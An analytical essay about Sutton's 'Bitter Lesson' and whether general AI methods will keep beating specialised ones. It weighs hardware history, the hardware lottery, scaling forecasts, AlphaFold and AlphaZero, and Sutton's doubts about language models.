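According to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that exploit computation beat all others in the end, by a wide margin. These methods keep improving as computers get more powerful, and Sutton names two, search and learning. A chess program searches when it works through possible moves and replies, and learns when it adjusts itself based on the results of its games.

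Sutton attributes the bitter lesson to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as though their computers will stay the same, and on a fixed computer, building in human knowledge of the problem is one of the few ways to do better. But within a few years, far more computation is available. Methods that can use it overtake programs built on expert knowledge, which have stopped improving and are often too complicated to benefit from faster machines.

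In chess, a program that relied on deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed about twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of the statistical approach, joked that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist, as Rogers (2026) recalls in a talk on the bitter lesson. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

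A later example comes from computer vision. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie describes spending months at Oxford designing neural networks with carefully chosen assumptions about images built in. In early 2021, a simple system beat his approach because its developers had used vastly more computation to train it.

The researcher Michael Nielsen objects that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so the lesson gives no guidance on what to build now. He also thinks Sutton chose favourable examples. Nobody makes a pocket calculator or an operating system by training a neural network to be one, and mathematical insight has done more than faster chips to speed up factoring large numbers.

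### Two halves of hardware history

Until about 2004, hardware followed a pattern like the bitter lesson, with general-purpose designs displacing specialized ones. The ENIAC, an American computer of 1946, could in theory carry out any calculation, but its users mainly computed artillery tables because even a slightly different calculation meant rewiring the machine by hand. John von Neumann's 1945 design for a computer that stores its instructions removed the need for rewiring. Some early supercomputers, such as Cray's, still used specialized hardware. According to Thompson and Spanuth, general-purpose chips then improved so fast that spending millions of dollars on a specialized design stopped making sense.

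In *The General Purpose Pendulum*, Loukides (2022) sees the same trend in whole devices. The word processor of the 1970s was in effect a computer built only for typing. The personal computer replaced it, and later also did the work of the stereo and the DVD player.

The trend turned when general-purpose chips went from gaining 48% a year in performance per dollar to gaining less than 10%. Sutton's argument depends on the same kind of rate. Suppose that expert knowledge gives a program a head start worth A times as much computation, and that the computation available to a rival general method grows at a continuous rate r. By the same formula as for a specialist's price advantage, the head start lasts:

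T = ln(A)/r

A tenfold head start lasts about six years at 48% annual growth and 30 years at 8%. A researcher would therefore learn the bitter lesson after six years at the faster rate, but could have a successful career at the slower rate before the program lost its lead. The formula assumes that the general method can turn extra computation into better results, which is why Sutton insists on search and learning.

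AI developers escaped most of the slowdown in CPUs by buying GPUs and TPUs, which have kept improving at about the earlier rate for neural networks. Epoch AI estimates that computation in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and cost grows 3.5-fold, which implies that each dollar buys roughly 43% more computation every year. Both estimates are rough, but the result is close to the rate at which general-purpose chips improved in 2000–2004.

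In both histories, therefore, the general option wins while it improves quickly. They diverged after 2004 because improvement in CPUs slowed, while the computation available to neural networks kept growing quickly.

### Methods and products

Sutton compares methods of building AI systems, whereas the chip analogy compares finished products. A general method can produce specialized products, as with AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. DeepMind used the same learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with each network starting with only the rules and learning by playing against itself. But each game required training a separate network, and the chess network cannot play Go. Supporters of general methods and supporters of specialist models can therefore both cite AlphaZero as a success.

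Chip design has had little like this, because engineers have had to work out most of each special-purpose circuit themselves. The closest equivalent is the software Taalas uses to lay out its hardwired chips.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson and use the same distinction, between domain knowledge and domain focus, to reconcile it with their case for specialisation. They expect that, as computation grows, people will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes. But they argue that such a system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

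Their main example, AlphaFold, complicates this because it succeeded with plenty of domain knowledge. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, in a comment that Nielsen quotes, credits rapid progress on protein folding to combining machine learning with knowledge such as symmetries. Rotating a protein doesn't change its shape, so a network with that fact built in does not have to learn it from examples. Rezende thinks the bitter lesson applies mostly where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist, adds that some calculations in particle physics are almost hopeless for a neural network unless its designers build in the symmetries.

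AlphaFold's later history fits Goldfeder and colleagues' argument better. For AlphaFold 3, Abramson and colleagues dropped the built-in treatment of rotation and let the network learn it from randomly rotated examples. The new version contained less knowledge about how molecules behave in space, but it still worked only on molecules.

It is less clear that focus keeps its value when skills transfer between fields. In programming contests, OpenAI's general model o3 made most of o1-ioi's hand-written selection procedure unnecessary, as Sutton would predict. Focus lasted longer than that procedure. Nvidia's 2026 specialists still beat the models they were derived from, although the larger specialist, which had less extra training, gained little.

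Goldfeder and colleagues derive the benefit of focus from limited resources, as if all time spent on another subject were lost. That fairly describes a chess network that has to learn Go, but not a language model that reasons better after training on program code. Removing the code to focus the model would remove useful practice. The benefit of focus therefore has to be measured for each pair of tasks.

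### General methods on special-purpose chips

Sutton mentions "special hardware and software" in his account of the 1997 chess match. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, used custom-built chess chips to examine up to roughly 200 million positions a second. It evaluated each position using about 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts.

Nielsen describes one of these features in detail. A rook is worth more on a file (a column of the board) with no pawns in its way. Deep Blue's designers gave the rook about half of that extra value if the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn. This rule was critically important in the second game of the match.

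Deep Blue combined a general method, search, with a lot of human knowledge and hardware built only for chess. Nielsen guesses that if someone had tried AlphaZero's approach in 1997, Deep Blue would have crushed it. Computation was then too expensive for learning to make up for the missing knowledge.

Neural networks needed special hardware as well. In 2008 Rajat Raina and colleagues ran some learning algorithms on a GPU up to 72.6 times as fast as the best CPU version. Four years later AlexNet, a network trained on GPUs, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which led much of the field to switch to deep learning. Thompson and Spanuth report that neural networks could not compete even with methods that made about five times as many errors as people before they moved to such chips.

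*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* argues that the flexibility that lets deep learning outperform models built by experts also means it needs far more computation. According to the paper, faster specialised hardware and a willingness to spend more eased that limit. Special-purpose chips are therefore one reason the bitter lesson held, since they helped make computation cheap for the methods that needed the most of it.

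The kind of specialisation also changed. Deep Blue's chips were useful only for chess, whereas a TPU is designed for the arithmetic that chess networks, protein models and language models have in common. AlphaZero trained on TPUs. Loukides points out that even GPUs are much less specialised than the dedicated vector processors that preceded them. Leading AI hardware can now serve more tasks than it could in 1997, even though it suits fewer kinds of calculation than a CPU does.

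More computation does not improve a method by itself. In MIT's *Q&A*, Neil Thompson says that the computing power behind weather forecasts has grown a trillionfold, and that forecasters had to keep redesigning their algorithms to use it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related objection to Sutton, arguing that AI's famous successes all took a great deal of human ingenuity. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton himself says that AI needs fancy algorithms, provided they scale with computation. In weather forecasting, at least, much of this kind of ingenuity went into using faster computers.

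### The hardware lottery

If general methods won partly because of their chips, they may have won for the wrong reason. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware can also make a good idea look like a failure for years. Neural networks, for example, made slow progress on CPUs, then advanced quickly on GPUs, which engineers had designed to draw images.

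Hooker, an AI researcher then at Google, warned that special-purpose chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue research ideas that don't suit those chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this warning to transformers, the network design behind most language models. Chip makers now optimise their products for transformers, so a rival design such as text diffusion might never get a fair trial, even if it would work better in the long run.

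Beren Millidge wrote *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) partly to dispute this picture. He argues that neural networks and brains differ mainly because their hardware differs. GPUs and living cells are efficient at different operations, so good solutions look different in each. On this view, a method is good in large part because it fits its hardware, and calling the outcome a lottery exaggerates the role of luck.

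Hooker and Millidge agree that chips help determine which methods succeed. This matters less for the contest between generalists and specialists than it may seem, because AlphaFold and GPT-6 are both neural networks and benefit from chips that multiply matrices quickly. The hardware lottery favours neural networks over other kinds of program. Broad networks' advantage over narrow ones comes mostly from having enough users to fill a batch.

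### Forecasts that scaling would run out

AI100's *SQ12. Does it appear “building in how we think” works*, written by a Stanford panel in 2021, described how AI had moved from general problem-solvers in the 1960s to hand-coded expert systems in the 1980s and back to general methods in the 2010s. It reported that these general methods were "running into limits", such as the end of Moore's law and a shortage of data, and suggested that the dominance of deep learning might be ending. Its model for the future was Dr. Fill, a program that won the 2021 American crossword tournament by combining deep learning with older AI techniques and knowledge specific to crosswords.

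The panel was right that the growth rate at the time could not last. OpenAI had calculated that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months, which is almost elevenfold growth a year. The current rate is fivefold a year. Over five years, the earlier rate would have multiplied computation by about 145,000, compared with about 3,000 at the current rate.

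The panel was wrong about what would follow, because deep learning remained dominant and general models kept improving. Part of what the panel proposed did happen, since general models now write and run ordinary programs to check their work. But they learned to use these tools in training, and nobody had to supply the rules of each subject. Data is still scarce where few examples exist. The panel's example was heart-lung transplants, of which surgeons had performed only a few hundred.

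Hooker made a newer version of the argument in a 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She notes that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights. She attributes much of recent progress to techniques that add little training computation, such as fine-tuning on instructions, distillation and looking up documents. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, also cites her point that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's error on text during its original training, and that the results for performance on actual tasks are unclear.

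The comparison with Falcon is weaker evidence than it seems because it is based on the number of weights, not the computation used in training. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six operations per weight per token, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama 7.2 × 10^23. Falcon has more than 22 times as many weights but took only about five times as much computation to train, because Llama was trained on more than four times as much data.

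The techniques Hooker lists, such as distillation and fine-tuning, work for law, chemistry and crosswords alike. They also don't return to building expert knowledge into systems, so a supporter of Sutton could accept nearly all of the essay. The essay is a stronger argument against building ever larger networks, and for cheap specialists derived from good general models, than it is against the bitter lesson.

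The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more positive about scaling laws. It says that the predictable relationship between scale and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size and covers tasks such as image recognition and writing code. It also warns that this relationship is an observed regularity that could break down, and that better scores need not bring in money. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted.

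Hooker has a commercial stake in the question. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, reports that her company, Adaption Labs, aims to build smaller systems that adapt to each task as it arrives. She told him that most laboratories would not quadruple the size of their models each year because the current architecture was saturating. That may be true of size, but the computation used in training has grown more than fourfold a year.

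### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton is less sure than many developers of large language models that these models are the bitter lesson in its purest form. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they clearly use massive computation but also put in lots of human knowledge. They learn from what people wrote, and the supply of such text is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

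AlphaZero is a good precedent for this forecast. It used no human games and became stronger than its predecessor AlphaGo, which began by imitating them. But few other activities are like Go, where a program can play as many games as its owners can pay for, at no risk, and always learns exactly who won.

Patel replied that the two kinds of learning can be done in sequence. A model trained on internet text can already solve some hard problems when reinforcement learning begins, so the training has correct answers to reward, and models made this way had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions by computation alone, whereas it has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He granted that developers could in principle start with human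 knowledge, but said that in practice people become attached to it and then lose to truly scalable methods.

Events since then have favoured Patel. Developers still start from language models and then train them by trial and error, and models made this way have topped an index of robot control. Sutton had said that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. That is hard to reconcile with a model that fits parts on a conveyor without a mistake, even though it did so only in simulation. His larger forecast remains open because it concerns methods that do not yet exist at a comparable scale.

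The disagreement is partly about what counts as human knowledge. In 2019 Sutton objected to researchers who wrote their own theories of chess or speech into a program. Developers of language models don't write in a theory of grammar, and the network finds the patterns itself. But Rogers is sceptical that language models succeeded because they didn't rely on human knowledge. She asks why, if more computation were the answer, developers also have to scale up the data and adjust its mix to suit the benchmarks. Choosing the mix takes judgement about each field, so some expert knowledge re-enters through the training data.

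Sutton is harsher about synthetic data, the artificial examples that developers generate when human text runs short. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, he calls it a mistake. Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab, gives the example of a drone that would navigate by echoes, like a bat. An expert would first have to work out which artificial data could teach this, so the method stays limited by human expertise. The interviewer pointed out that several self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to keep correcting those simulations against the real world.

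This rests on what Sutton and Javed call the "big world hypothesis". The world is so much more complex than any agent that every agent has to rely on approximations, and should tune them to the part of the world it is in. This is an argument for specialists, even though people quote Sutton in support of generalists. Agents produced by one general learning method would start as copies and diverge, so an agent in a hospital would learn different things from one in a shipyard.

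It would also be expensive to run. If every customer's agent keeps changing all its weights, a provider can no longer read one set of weights for many users at once. Sutton's agents would each need their own chip, or would have to store what they learn in something as small as an adapter. Hooker's company is exploring a version of the second option, in which a system picks from a collection of adapters according to the question and leaves the main model's weights unchanged.

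### If computation stops getting cheaper

Sutton's thesis depends on a trend that could end. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts that growth in compute will slow soon. Investors who are unsure of their returns will expand in smaller steps, and each tenfold increase in scale lengthens the wait between starting a project and selling a product. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that compute was growing fivefold a year.

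The formula for a head start shows how much depends on this. For expert knowledge worth ten or a hundred times as much computation, the lead over a general method lasts:

| What still improves | Yearly gain | Tenfold head start | Hundredfold head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and spending, as now | 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Price only, as now | 1.43-fold | 6.5 years | 13 years |
| Price only, at the CPU rate of 2008–2013 | 1.08-fold | 30 years | 60 years |
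| Neither | None | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

Most of the present growth in compute comes from spending, which Sutton's essay does not mention. If spending levelled off while chips kept improving at the same rate, hand-built knowledge would keep its value more than four times as long as it does now.

General methods would still gain from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these gains are roughly threefold a year, and at that rate a tenfold head start lasts about two years. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so this progress would probably slow too if computation became scarce.

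In 2026, the price of generated text fell while GPU rents rose, so general models can evidently get cheaper for a while when the hardware does not. This is a small and imperfect test. Rents also reflect how scarce chips are, and the chips themselves kept improving.

Nielsen expects the bitter lesson to weaken slowly. He guesses that computation per dollar may still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, through specialised chips, three-dimensional circuits and any remaining gains in manufacturing. A millionfold improvement over thirty years would require growth of 58% a year, faster than CPUs improved even in 2000–2004. His guess looks optimistic, since moving a calculation from a CPU to a special-purpose chip brings a large gain only once.

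Thompson and Spanuth's account of chips suggests a similar forecast for models. When general models improve slowly, a specialized model has longer to earn back its fixed cost. Goldfeder and colleagues would add that a developer with a fixed budget cannot reduce negative transfer by enlarging the network, so specializing should bring a larger benefit. Specialists derived from general models would gain the most, because they keep the broad training already paid for and would need rebuilding less often.

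Hooker's two essays point to different consequences. The 2020 essay implies that AI could get stuck, since chip makers would get more speed from designs tailored to today's networks and a new idea would need new hardware to compete. In the 2025 essay, less reliable gains from computation help researchers without billion-dollar data centres, because cleverer training and better data would matter more.

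The leading general models might also lose part of their lead over cheaper ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that exponential growth in computing can continue only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for it, as it has so far. If revenue falls behind, the gap in computation may shrink between frontier models and "meek" ones trained on modest budgets. A hospital or an accounting firm could then start its specialist from an inexpensive general model nearly as good as the best.
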